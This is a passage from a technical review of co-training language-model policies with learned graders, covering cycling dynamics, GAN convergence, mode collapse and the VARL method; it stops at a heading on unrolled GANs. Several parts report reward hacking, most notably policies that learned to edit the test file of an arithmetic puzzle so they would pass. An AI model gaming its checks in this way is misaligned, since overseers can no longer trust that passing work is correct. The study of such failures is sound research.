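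*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct a flawed reward function during training, froze the corrected version, and trained new policies on it from scratch. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than the correction had taken. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the correction.

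## Do the policy and the grader chase each other in circles?

In Arora and colleagues' three-point example, training never settled even though an equilibrium existed. Both players in that example made their best response at every turn. Real training takes small gradient steps instead, but these can also go in circles.

### The simplest cycle

In the simplest game that cycles, each player controls one number, and the payoff is

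$$V(\theta,\phi)=\theta\phi$$

One player chooses $\theta$ to minimise $V$ and the other chooses $\phi$ to maximise it. As a rough picture of co-training, let $\theta$ be how much longer the policy's responses are than its references, and $\phi$ how heavily the grader penalises length. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\phi=0$, where the lengths match and length doesn't affect the grade.

The slope of $V$ is $\phi$ in the $\theta$ direction and $\theta$ in the $\phi$ direction. If both players take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time, then

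$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-h\phi_t,\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\phi_t+h\theta_t$$

Squaring and adding these cancels the cross terms and leaves $\theta_{t+1}^2+\phi_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)(\theta_t^2+\phi_t^2)$. With $h=0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at each step, and by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps.

Suppose training starts at $\theta=1$ and $\phi=0$. The responses are too long, so the length penalty rises and the policy shortens them. When they reach the right length, the penalty is at its highest, so they keep getting shorter. The penalty then falls and eventually becomes a reward for length, which lengthens the responses until they are too long again. One cycle takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther from the equilibrium than it began. With $h=0.01$, a cycle takes about 628 steps and ends 3% farther away, so smaller steps slow the outward drift but never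 reverse it.

Co-training usually alternates the two updates. If $\phi$ moves second and uses the new value of $\theta$, the quantity $\theta^2+\phi^2-h\theta\phi$ stays exactly constant, so the path is a closed ellipse. Starting at distance 1 from the equilibrium with $h=0.1$, the pair always stays at a distance between 0.976 and 1.026.

A quadratic penalty on one player is enough to stop this. Suppose the grader instead maximises $\theta\phi-\frac{\gamma}{2}\phi^2$. In continuous time,

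$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{\theta^2+\phi^2}{2}=-\gamma\phi^2$$

so the distance falls whenever $\phi$ isn't zero, and for $\gamma<2$ the path is an inward spiral. With alternating steps, the distance shrinks on average by a factor of $\sqrt{1-h\gamma}$ per step. For $h=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, about 8% of it remains after 100 steps. Simultaneous steps need a penalty of at least a certain strength, because they spiral inward only if $\gamma>h$. Putting the same penalty on $\theta$ instead has the same effect.

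### Which GAN training methods converge

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reproduced this game in a GAN with one parameter per network. All the real data lie at 0, the generator places all its samples at $\theta$, and the discriminator is the line $D(x)=\phi x$. With the simplest loss, the objective is exactly $\theta\phi$. With the original GAN loss, the two parameters rotate half as fast near the equilibrium but still don't settle. Even if the generator starts exactly on the data, nothing pushes the discriminator's slope $\phi$ to zero, and any nonzero slope moves the generator away.

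The paper then examines which methods converge in general, if training starts near an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. The answer depends on whether the data fill the whole space or lie on a thinner subset of it. Photographs probably lie on a thin subset, since nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise.

| Training method | Data fill the space | Data lie on a thin subset |
|---|---|---|
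| Original GAN | Converges | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN | Not always | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN with a penalty pulling the slope towards 1 | Not always | Not always |
| Original GAN with random noise on the samples | Converges | Converges |
| Original GAN with a penalty pulling the slope towards 0 | Converges | Converges |

In the one-parameter Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's best slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ when $\theta$ changes sign, and a fixed number of discriminator steps can't track the jump. The penalty in the third row doesn't help because it pushes the slope towards 1, but the slope is 0 at equilibrium. In the one-parameter GAN, the penalty in the last row becomes $\frac{\gamma}{2}\phi^2$, the quadratic penalty from the game above. With the original loss, the rotation disappears at $\gamma=1$.

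For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence with this penalty if some generator can match the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any departure from it. They also found that unpenalised GANs soon lost variety in their output when trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on large photographs of faces, while penalised ones trained stably. They note that other researchers have had good results with the Wasserstein penalty in the third row, so the theory isn't a complete guide to practice.

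### Optimistic updates

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, left the objective alone and changed the update rule. Each player uses its last gradient to predict its next one:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-2h\phi_t+h\phi_{t-1},\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\phi_t+2h\theta_t-h\theta_{t-1}$$

The extra term is the change in the gradient since the last step, so each player reacts to where the other is heading. With $h=0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.6 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times under ordinary gradient descent. For a broad class of games in which the payoff is a product of the two players' choices, the final state provably ends up near an equilibrium, and closer to it with smaller steps. Ordinary gradient descent has a guarantee only for the average state over training, and that guarantee doesn't extend to averaging the weights of neural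 networks.

Daskalakis and colleagues tested optimistic updates on a Wasserstein GAN that had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. Ordinary training kept circling the correct mean. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps all made the circle smaller but didn't remove it, while optimistic updates converged. On short DNA sequences, optimistic updates worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. They expected this because a player's next gradient is harder to predict when its opponent moves several times in between.

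A developer could use the same rule in co-training but would have to store one more gradient. Noise might be a problem, because reinforcement learning estimates the policy's gradient from a few sampled responses. If the noise in successive batches is independent, the rule's combination of two gradients has five times the variance of a single gradient.

### Damping in a language model's loop

A reference-trained grader has some damping built in. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. The reference writer uses A with probability $p$ and the policy uses it with probability $s$. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of $s$, and let $\phi$ be the grader's score for A minus its score for B. If both players follow exact gradients at the same rate, then close to the equilibrium

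$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=\tfrac12(p-s)-\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\phi,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=p(1-p)\,\phi$$

The first term in $d\phi/dt$ produces the chase. The second comes from the Bradley–Terry loss and acts like the quadratic penalty. Solving the equations shows that each lap ends at about 9% of its starting distance, whatever the value of $p$, so this ideal loop settles quickly.

The loop is damped because the reference writer and the policy both use A and B, so some training examples always count against an extreme score. But long responses almost never repeat, and a large grader may find some feature that separates nearly all of the policy's responses from the references. The loop then has little damping, as in a GAN whose data lie on a thin subset of the space.

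The usual policy update may weaken the damping further. It divides the grader's scores by their spread, so the policy's steps don't shrink as the scores get closer together.

This also makes gradient penalties hard to transfer. A penalty on the discriminator's slope directly limits a GAN generator's movement, but a language model's policy receives only the grader's scores. A developer could instead penalise large differences between scores, but if the penalty shrank every difference by the same factor, dividing the scores by their spread would undo it.

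The KL penalty is easier to map onto the theory. Near a fixed reference model it is roughly quadratic in the policy's parameters, so it acts as damping on the policy. In the $\theta\phi$ game with steps of 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.001, the value that Chi and colleagues used, takes about 14,000 alternating steps to halve the distance to equilibrium. Their adversarial phase lasted about 1,600 steps. The units of the toy game don't carry over exactly to a language model, but a penalty this weak is unlikely to be what prevents cycling. A KL penalty measured from the previous round's policy, as in *Mutual-Taught*, makes each step smaller but doesn't provide this damping, so the policy and grader can still cycle.

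### What co-training runs show

In Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method from Chi and colleagues, the grader starts as a copy of the policy with an extra output for the score. The grader warms up during the policy's initial fine-tuning, and then the two train together for two passes. GAD scored higher than plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text for all five student models on all four test sets. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on the main test set, compared with 51.7 for the teacher.

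The results depend on the balance between the two models. When the researchers skipped the grader's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter grader lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

These runs are weak evidence about cycling. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and, for each run, reported the highest-scoring one with an acceptable response length, so a policy that cycled could still score well. The 14-billion-parameter student also wrote 439 tokens per response on average, against the teacher's 329, so it hadn't reached the equilibrium at which the two write alike.

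Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, offer better evidence that a loop can settle. They trained models that handle both images and text alongside a grader, using responses from Gemini 3 Flash as references. One part of the grader scored descriptions of the image and another scored the reasoning. They left out the KL penalty because it would have pulled the policy back towards the model they wanted to correct. The gap between the grader's scores for the references and for the policy's responses rose at first, then levelled off after more oscillation for reasoning than for image descriptions. They normally stopped after 500 steps but continued to 900 to check that the gap stayed level. A level gap shows that the grader's advantage had stopped changing, but the responses might still have been changing.

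Without the initial fine-tuning, the grader easily told the two kinds of response apart and the policy drifted into degenerate output. After a final stage of training on verifiable answers, accuracy averaged 49.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for the full procedure. This failure isn't a cycle, because the grader wins outright and the policy stops getting useful feedback.

### Giving the grader a memory

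A grader that trains only on the current policy's responses may forget what it learned about earlier ones. If the policy stops using an exploit, the exploit disappears from the training data. The grader may then lose its defence, and the policy can return to the exploit. This forgetting could cause a cycle even if the grader has enough capacity to guard against every exploit at once.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tried to prevent this in GAD. They kept a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons between teacher and policy responses, or about 16 training steps' worth. Half of each grader batch came from this pool and half from the current policy. The batch size didn't change, and the policy still trained only on its own new responses.

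Their main theorem says what the grader learns from such a mixture. Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution and $q$ the distribution of all the responses that the grader sees on the losing side. The ideal score keeps its log-ratio form, with $q$ in place of the current policy $\pi$:

$$r^*(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}+\text{constant}$$

If the pool has distribution $h$ and supplies half of each batch, then $q=\frac12\pi+\frac12h$.

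In their example, the teacher writes response A 80% of the time and the policy writes it 20% of the time. A grader trained only on current responses scores A higher than B by $\log 16\approx2.77$. If recent policies wrote A half the time, an equal mixture of current and recent responses contains A 35% of the time, and the gap falls to about 2.01. The grader still scores A higher, but the reward depends less on any single version of the policy.

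In this two-response example, the smaller gap wouldn't change the policy's update, because the update divides scores by their spread. Ma and colleagues note that the pool matters only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores. That can happen with three responses. Suppose the teacher writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the current policy 20%, 20% and 60%, and the pool 30%, 50% and 20%. Adding the pool moves the second response's score from 76% to 54% of the way between the lowest score and the highest.

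Training the grader on a pool of recent responses also delays its reaction to the policy. Suppose the teacher and the current policy both write A half the time, but A makes up only 20% of the pool. The grader still scores A higher than B by 0.62, so the policy overshoots. In the $\theta\phi$ game, this kind of delay makes cycling worse. If the grader's step uses half the policy's current position and half its position eight steps earlier, the alternating orbit grows by about 1.6% per step instead of staying the same size. A pool can therefore fix forgetting, but it doesn't damp the rotation. Whether it helps overall depends on whether the benefit of fixing forgetting is larger than the harm from the delay.

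The pool helped modestly in the experiments. The researchers trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three other models judged their answers on four test sets. Each judge rated the student's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The student's score was its share of the two ratings' total, so 50% means parity. This score is not a win rate. The pool raised it over standard GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, and the gain averaged over the test sets was between 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points. The 24 comparisons overlap too much to count as independent tests.

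They also measured how often the grader scored the teacher's response above the current policy's, just before each grader update. The figures come from one run of 748 updates for each method:

| Grader accuracy | Current responses only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over training | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Minimum | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Updates below chance (0.5) | 6 | 1 |

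A drop below chance means that the policy has found responses the grader scores above the teacher's, and the grader then has to catch up. This is not much like the cycle in the $\theta\phi$ game. On a closed orbit, $\phi$ has the wrong sign half the time, so a cycling grader would be below chance in about half of the updates. This grader was below chance in 6 of 748, and its average accuracy was close to 0.9. Accuracy would be 0.5 at an equilibrium in which the policy matches the teacher, so the pair spent nearly all of its time far from that point, with the grader ahead.

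The results therefore show a moving target but don't establish cycling. Individual features could still cycle while overall accuracy stays high. To find out, developers could save the policy at regular intervals and compare its responses across checkpoints. In a cycle, the policy would drift away from an early checkpoint and later resemble it again.

### Preferences that go in circles

A label-trained pair can cycle even without forgetting or exploits if people's preferences form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, judges might prefer a concise answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to a friendly one, and a friendly answer to a concise one, if a different quality stands out in each comparison.

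A Bradley–Terry grader can't represent preferences that form a loop, because it gives each response a single score. The scores it learns depend on which responses it compares. Suppose judges choose paper over rock, scissors over paper and rock over scissors, each three times out of four. If the policy almost always writes rock, nearly all the informative comparisons involve rock. The grader then scores paper about 1.10 above rock and scissors about 1.10 below it. Training moves the policy towards paper, judges favour scissors in the new comparisons, and the cycle continues. A larger grader wouldn't help, since no set of single scores fits these preferences.

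Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this kind of loop without a grader. They studied Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a policy directly on pairwise preferences. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that judges prefer response $i$ to response $j$. With $\beta$ as the KL coefficient, each round of training gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big)$$

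$\mu_t$ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. A fraction $\lambda$ of it comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference model follows the policy. The reference is fixed when $\alpha = 0$ and is always the latest policy when $\alpha = 1$.

For a rock-paper-scissors loop in which the favourite wins with probability $\frac12+a$, with uniform $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and fixed source, Chen and colleagues proved that the policy keeps oscillating around the uniform distribution if

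$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

With $a=0.25$, a fixed reference and comparisons only from the current policy, the policy oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.14. With $\alpha=0.9$ the threshold rises to about 0.33. With $\alpha=1$ the policy oscillates for any $\beta$, as long as some of the comparisons come from the current policy. The pull towards a fixed point provides the damping, as in the $\theta\phi$ game.

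They also proved that training converges for any set of preferences if $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ are small enough. Using some comparisons from a fixed source helps because these don't change as the policy changes. The pool in persistent-negative training does change with the policy, a few steps behind, because it contains recent responses.

They checked the theory on 118 sets of looping preferences, running 3,000 rounds on each. Oscillations were larger on average at higher $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$, although their size varied a good deal between sets. Each set was a table of preferences among four responses, and the calculations involved no language model. The researchers built the tables from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset, choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses, which itself creates some loops. Another 4,924 tables had a consistent order, but neither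 count measures how often real judges' preferences form loops.

Developers can check for loops in the judges' preferences before co-training starts. They can fix a set of responses for each prompt, have judges compare every pair, and count the cases where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If there are few loops and the policy still cycles during co-training, it is more likely to be reacting to its grader than to the judges.

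## Does the policy collapse onto a few outputs?

Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a model's output. A GAN trained on photographs of many animals may end up producing only a few breeds of dog. GAN researchers attribute this to the contest between the GAN's two networks, but a language model can lose variety in the same way without such a contest.

### How a GAN collapses

Barnett's result on fixed discriminators, that the best generator produces a single highest-scoring output, follows from the part of the GAN objective that the generator can influence:

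$$\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,\log(1-D(x))$$

This is a weighted average with weights $p_{\text{gen}}$, so it is lowest when all the weight is on one point. The data distribution doesn't appear in the sum, so covering the data doesn't help the generator.

Suppose the data consist of ten equally common images and the generator produces only image 1. The optimal discriminator then gives image 1 a score of $0.1/(0.1+1)\approx0.09$ and every other image a score of 1. The generator does best by moving all its output to another image, say image 2. The score of image 2 then drops to 0.09 and that of image 1 returns to 1. The generator can cycle through the ten images forever without producing two of them at once.

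Collapse helps the generator only because its update doesn't account for this reaction. Against a discriminator that always responds optimally, the generator's loss is $-0.34$ if it produces only one image and $-1.39$ if it produces all ten equally often. Unrolling uses this difference by computing the generator's update through simulated discriminator updates.

### What a small discriminator can miss

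In the ten-image game, the discriminator detects the collapse at once. Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator of limited size may never detect it. Suppose the generator reproduces only a random sample of $N$ real examples, each equally often. If the discriminator has $m$ parameters and $N$ is at least about $m\log(m/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$, then with high probability no discriminator of that size can gain more than $\epsilon$ by telling the $N$ examples from the full distribution. The bound on $N$ and the argument are the same as in their theorem on mixtures of generators. Training the discriminator on more real data doesn't help, because its size is the constraint.

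An unlimited discriminator would separate the two easily. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a normal distribution and a finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the maximum. Arora and colleagues also saw collapse within their mixtures of five generators, where the weights on some generators shrank during training. They added a penalty to keep the weights close to equal.

For a grader with 7 billion parameters and $\epsilon=0.1$, $N$ is about 700 billion before the logarithm and the constants, and a policy with that many distinct responses has not collapsed in any ordinary sense. But users of a language model care about variety among the responses to one prompt, which a grader of any size may be unable to detect. Suppose the reference writer answers each prompt once, and the policy always gives the same answer to a given prompt, drawn at random from what the reference writer might have written.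 If each prompt appears only once in training, the policy's pairs of prompt and response look exactly like the references, so the grader has no difference to learn.

This makes the discriminator's accuracy a poor test for collapse. *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no obvious collapse in a generator of example arguments, on the grounds that the discriminator's accuracy kept dropping after generator updates, whereas repetitive output should be easy to catch. But in the ten-image game, accuracy also drops each time the generator jumps to a new image, even though it produces only one image at a time. Scoring responses individually doesn't reveal collapse either, because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, collapsed outputs do well on any per-response measure. To detect collapse, developers have to sample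 several responses to the same prompt and compare them.

### Losing variety without an opponent

A policy's average score, $\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$, is a weighted average too, so without a penalty the best policy gives the top-scoring response every time, even if the grader never changes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even with a score that captured human preferences perfectly. People would still not want a model that could write only the best sentence.

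The KL penalty softens this. At the best policy for a fixed grader, $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every response, which gives the reweighted reference model

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the policy's objective, its average score minus the KL penalty, shows that the objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. Training therefore amounts to matching the distribution $\pi^*$, and if $\pi^*$ is narrow, successful training produces a narrow policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this is the usual situation with language models.

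Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference model. Their scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The best policy depends strongly on $\beta$:

| Response | Score | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 40% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| B | 0.9 | 36% | 27% | 0.005% |
| C | 0.5 | 24% | 0.5% | about 0 |

B is nearly as good as A, but at $\beta=0.01$ the policy almost never uses it. A gap of $g$ between two scores multiplies the odds by $e^{g/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.001$, the weight in Chi and colleagues' experiments, a gap of 0.01 can make the higher-scoring response 22,000 times as likely as the other.

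*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the very weak sense that every response keeps a nonzero probability if the reference model gives it one. In the last column of the table, the policy meets that condition even though it produces B only about once in 22,000 samples.

If two responses have the same score, their exponential factors cancel and their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the reference model. If one correct answer starts out five times as common as another with the same score, it stays five times as common, whatever $\beta$ is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen's group, proposes raising the scores of good but rare responses. Adding $\beta\log 5$ to the rarer answer's score, or 0.16 at $\beta=0.1$, makes the two equally likely. The paper reports that this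 increased variety without lowering quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

Gradient training can narrow the policy further than $\pi^*$ requires. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) for each response and trains without a penalty. The logit of response $y$ then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, responses that are already common get larger updates. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which the rich get richer, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it explains why collapse persists even when developers tune the penalty and other safeguards carefully.

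Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. The grader scores each correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0. By the time training has reduced the wrong answer to 1%, the two correct answers are at about 96% and 3%. Their ratio has grown from 5 to 33, although the grader scored them equally throughout.

A policy can also collapse because its network can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case with pass/fail scores, where training has to choose among the policies the network can represent. Suppose one of these is varied, passes 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference model, while another is narrow, passes 99% of the time and has a divergence of 3. Training favors the narrow one if $0.04/\beta>2.5$, or $\beta<0.016$. As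 $\beta$ approaches zero, even a small advantage in pass rate outweighs any fixed loss of variety.

All these cases can occur with a fixed grader, so a loss of variety in a co-trained policy isn't enough to show GAN-like dynamics. Saved checkpoints could help separate the two causes, because in the ten-image game the favoured output changes each time the discriminator updates, while a policy that collapses against fixed scores settles on one response.

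### How much variety ordinary training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output diversity in Olmo 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after every training stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning by the average distance between their sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

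They followed three training routes from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Two of them, Think and Instruct, start with fine-tuning on example responses. Both then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate grader, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The third route, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

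| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity comes before reinforcement learning starts. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider mix, and Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the drop to how narrow the examples were. The loss from reinforcement learning varies by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

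In theory, a policy without a penalty ends up with one response, so RL-Zero's 93% looks surprising. Part of the explanation is that a checker gives every correct answer the same score. The policies were also far from the optimum. RL-Zero models solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses alone, 57–64% of the drop remained on the mathematics tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the majority answer of 16 attempts raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's 16 answers were nearly identical. In creative writing, Think's and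 Instruct's stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Other researchers see the same trade-off in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how pass@k often drops under reinforcement learning with checkable rewards even as single-attempt accuracy rises. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that studies have also found such losses in supervised fine-tuning. None of these methods uses an adversary.

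### What each kind of grader rewards

The two grader designs treat a narrow policy very differently. Here, the policy from the earlier example gives responses A, B and C the shares it reached at $\beta=0.1$, while a reference writer uses all three equally often. The reference-trained grader's scores are again $\log(p/\pi)$.

| Response | Policy's share | Label-trained score | Reference-trained score |
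|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1.0 | −0.78 |
| B | 27% | 0.9 | +0.22 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.5 | +4.22 |

The label-trained grader still scores A highest, because its score doesn't depend on how often the policy repeats a response. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) traces the uniform output of image generators to the same cause, a reward that rates the quality of each image separately. The reference-trained grader now scores A below B and C, which pushes the policy back towards variety.

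That push works only while the grader keeps learning. If developers froze the reference-trained grader at the scores in the table and trained the policy to its optimum, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model, C would rise from 0.5% to about 98%. This is the same collapse that occurs in GANs, now onto C. Methods of this kind therefore try to limit overreaction. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) caps the magnitude of each token's score, updates the discriminator several times per policy step, and trains it partly on stored older responses.

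A reference-trained grader also restores only the variety in its references. If they come from one or two teachers, a policy that matches them perfectly will be as narrow as those teachers, and Think's fine-tuning stage suggests that teachers' outputs can be very narrow.

### Combining a checker with a discriminator

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a correctness reward with a reference-trained discriminator. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), multiplies the two:

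$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is correct}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that $y$ is a reference demonstration, and $\phi$ extracts the part of the response that the discriminator should compare, such as the final code without the reasoning. An incorrect response gets no reward, however much it resembles the references.

The expected reward is the policy's pass rate times the average of $D$ over its correct responses. This is why the reward uses $D$ itself and not the log-odds. Under an optimal discriminator, the average log-odds is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive, and a policy could lose reward by being correct more often. $D$ avoids this because it always lies between 0 and 1. If A, B and C were all correct, the optimal $D$ would score them 0.31, 0.55 and 0.99, which reverses the policy's preferences as the log-ratio does, but with bounded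 values. The average of $D$ reaches its maximum, 1/2, when the distribution of the policy's correct responses matches that of the references.

The policy and the discriminator begin as separate copies of the same model. At each step the policy writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts. Damani and colleagues leave out the usual division of scores by their spread, which can weaken damping. They use several measures to keep the loop stable:

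- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- It sees only those policy responses that pass the checker, so it learns to separate correct responses from references and not just to spot errors.
- Half of the policy responses it trains on come from a buffer of recent ones and half from a random sample of all passing responses so far. Ma and colleagues' pool, by contrast, reached back only about 16 steps.
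- It updates only when its accuracy on the latest responses falls below 80%, which keeps it from getting too far ahead.

#### Bug fixing

The first task was repairing Python programs. Each of the 22,000 training examples came with unit tests and a human fix. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how many tokens each fix changed. With VARL, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of the model's edits closely matched those of human programmers. Reinforcement learning on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

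#### Stories

The second task trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories, with 25,000 human stories from Reddit as references. No checker can verify a story, so another language model judged whether the policy's story was better than the human one. This judge stayed fixed, so without the discriminator the setup is ordinary training against a frozen grader. A different, stronger judge did the final evaluation.

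VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone raised it slightly more but produced the least varied stories of any method. Damani and colleagues measured variety by having a language model label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and computing how evenly the labels were spread. More than half of the judge-only stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

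For this task the discriminator read short summaries of each story's plot, characters and style. When it read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. This is the back-and-forth that the $\theta\phi$ game describes, and it stopped when the researchers hid length from the discriminator.

#### A checker that the policy can cheat

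The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by editing the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them edited the test. Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored its solutions separately with the original test.

With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the original test directly, and the cheating rate was 1%. The policy trained with reinforcement learning on the editable test quickly learned to cheat. In the VARL run, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the policy's work and gave it lower scores.

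That account fits the log-ratio for a rise in cheating, but it doesn't fully explain the final rate. The references cheat 10% of the time. If the policy cheats only 1% of the time, an optimal discriminator trained on current responses would score cheating at about 0.9 and honest answers at about 0.5, which would push the cheating rate back up. The buffer of older responses may have prevented this. It still contains the cheating from around step 30, so the discriminator continues to associate cheating with the policy.

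Multiplying the two rewards mattered here because adding them meant that a cheating response could still earn the reward for passing the test, even after the discriminator had caught it. The choice made little difference on bug fixing.

#### Without the checker

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's score alone. On bug fixing, this kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. The stories stayed close to the human ones and won only slightly more often. On the arithmetic puzzle, the policy rarely cheated, but its accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. A reference-trained grader therefore preserved the style of the references in all three tasks but did little to improve correctness. Chi and colleagues got better answers from a discriminator alone, but a language model judged those answers on general quality and no checker tested their correctness.

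#### A KL penalty instead

A simpler alternative is to fine-tune on the references and then train on the checker with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. Damani and colleagues tried penalty weights of $\beta=0$, 0.001 and 0.01 on the stories and the puzzle. A stronger penalty kept the stories more human-like but lowered the win rate, and none of the policies came as close to the human stories as VARL did. On the puzzle, cheating stayed above 96% at every weight. Damani and colleagues argue that the penalty works token by token, while a cheating response can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one.

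The range of $\beta$ may also explain part of this. With pass/fail rewards, even $\beta=0.01$ multiplies the odds of a passing response over a failing one by $e^{100}$, so none of the penalties was strong enough to hold the policy near its starting point. A much larger $\beta$ might have reduced cheating, probably with some loss of accuracy.

The evidence on variety is also limited because the 15 story features describe 200 stories as a group. They can't show whether the policy would write 16 different stories for the same prompt, which is what Karouzos and colleagues measured. VARL's design may not preserve variety within a prompt. Each prompt has one reference, the discriminator trains on only one of the policy's eight responses to it, and training makes a single pass through the data. The discriminator therefore has little chance to detect that the other seven responses are nearly the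 same. A direct test would sample several responses per prompt from policies trained with and without the discriminator, and compare the variety among the correct ones.

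## What changes when the policy anticipates the grader's next update?

Ordinary training computes each update as if the other model won't change, which is why the generator in the ten-image game kept jumping to new images. Unrolling includes the other model's reaction when computing the update.

### Unrolled GANs

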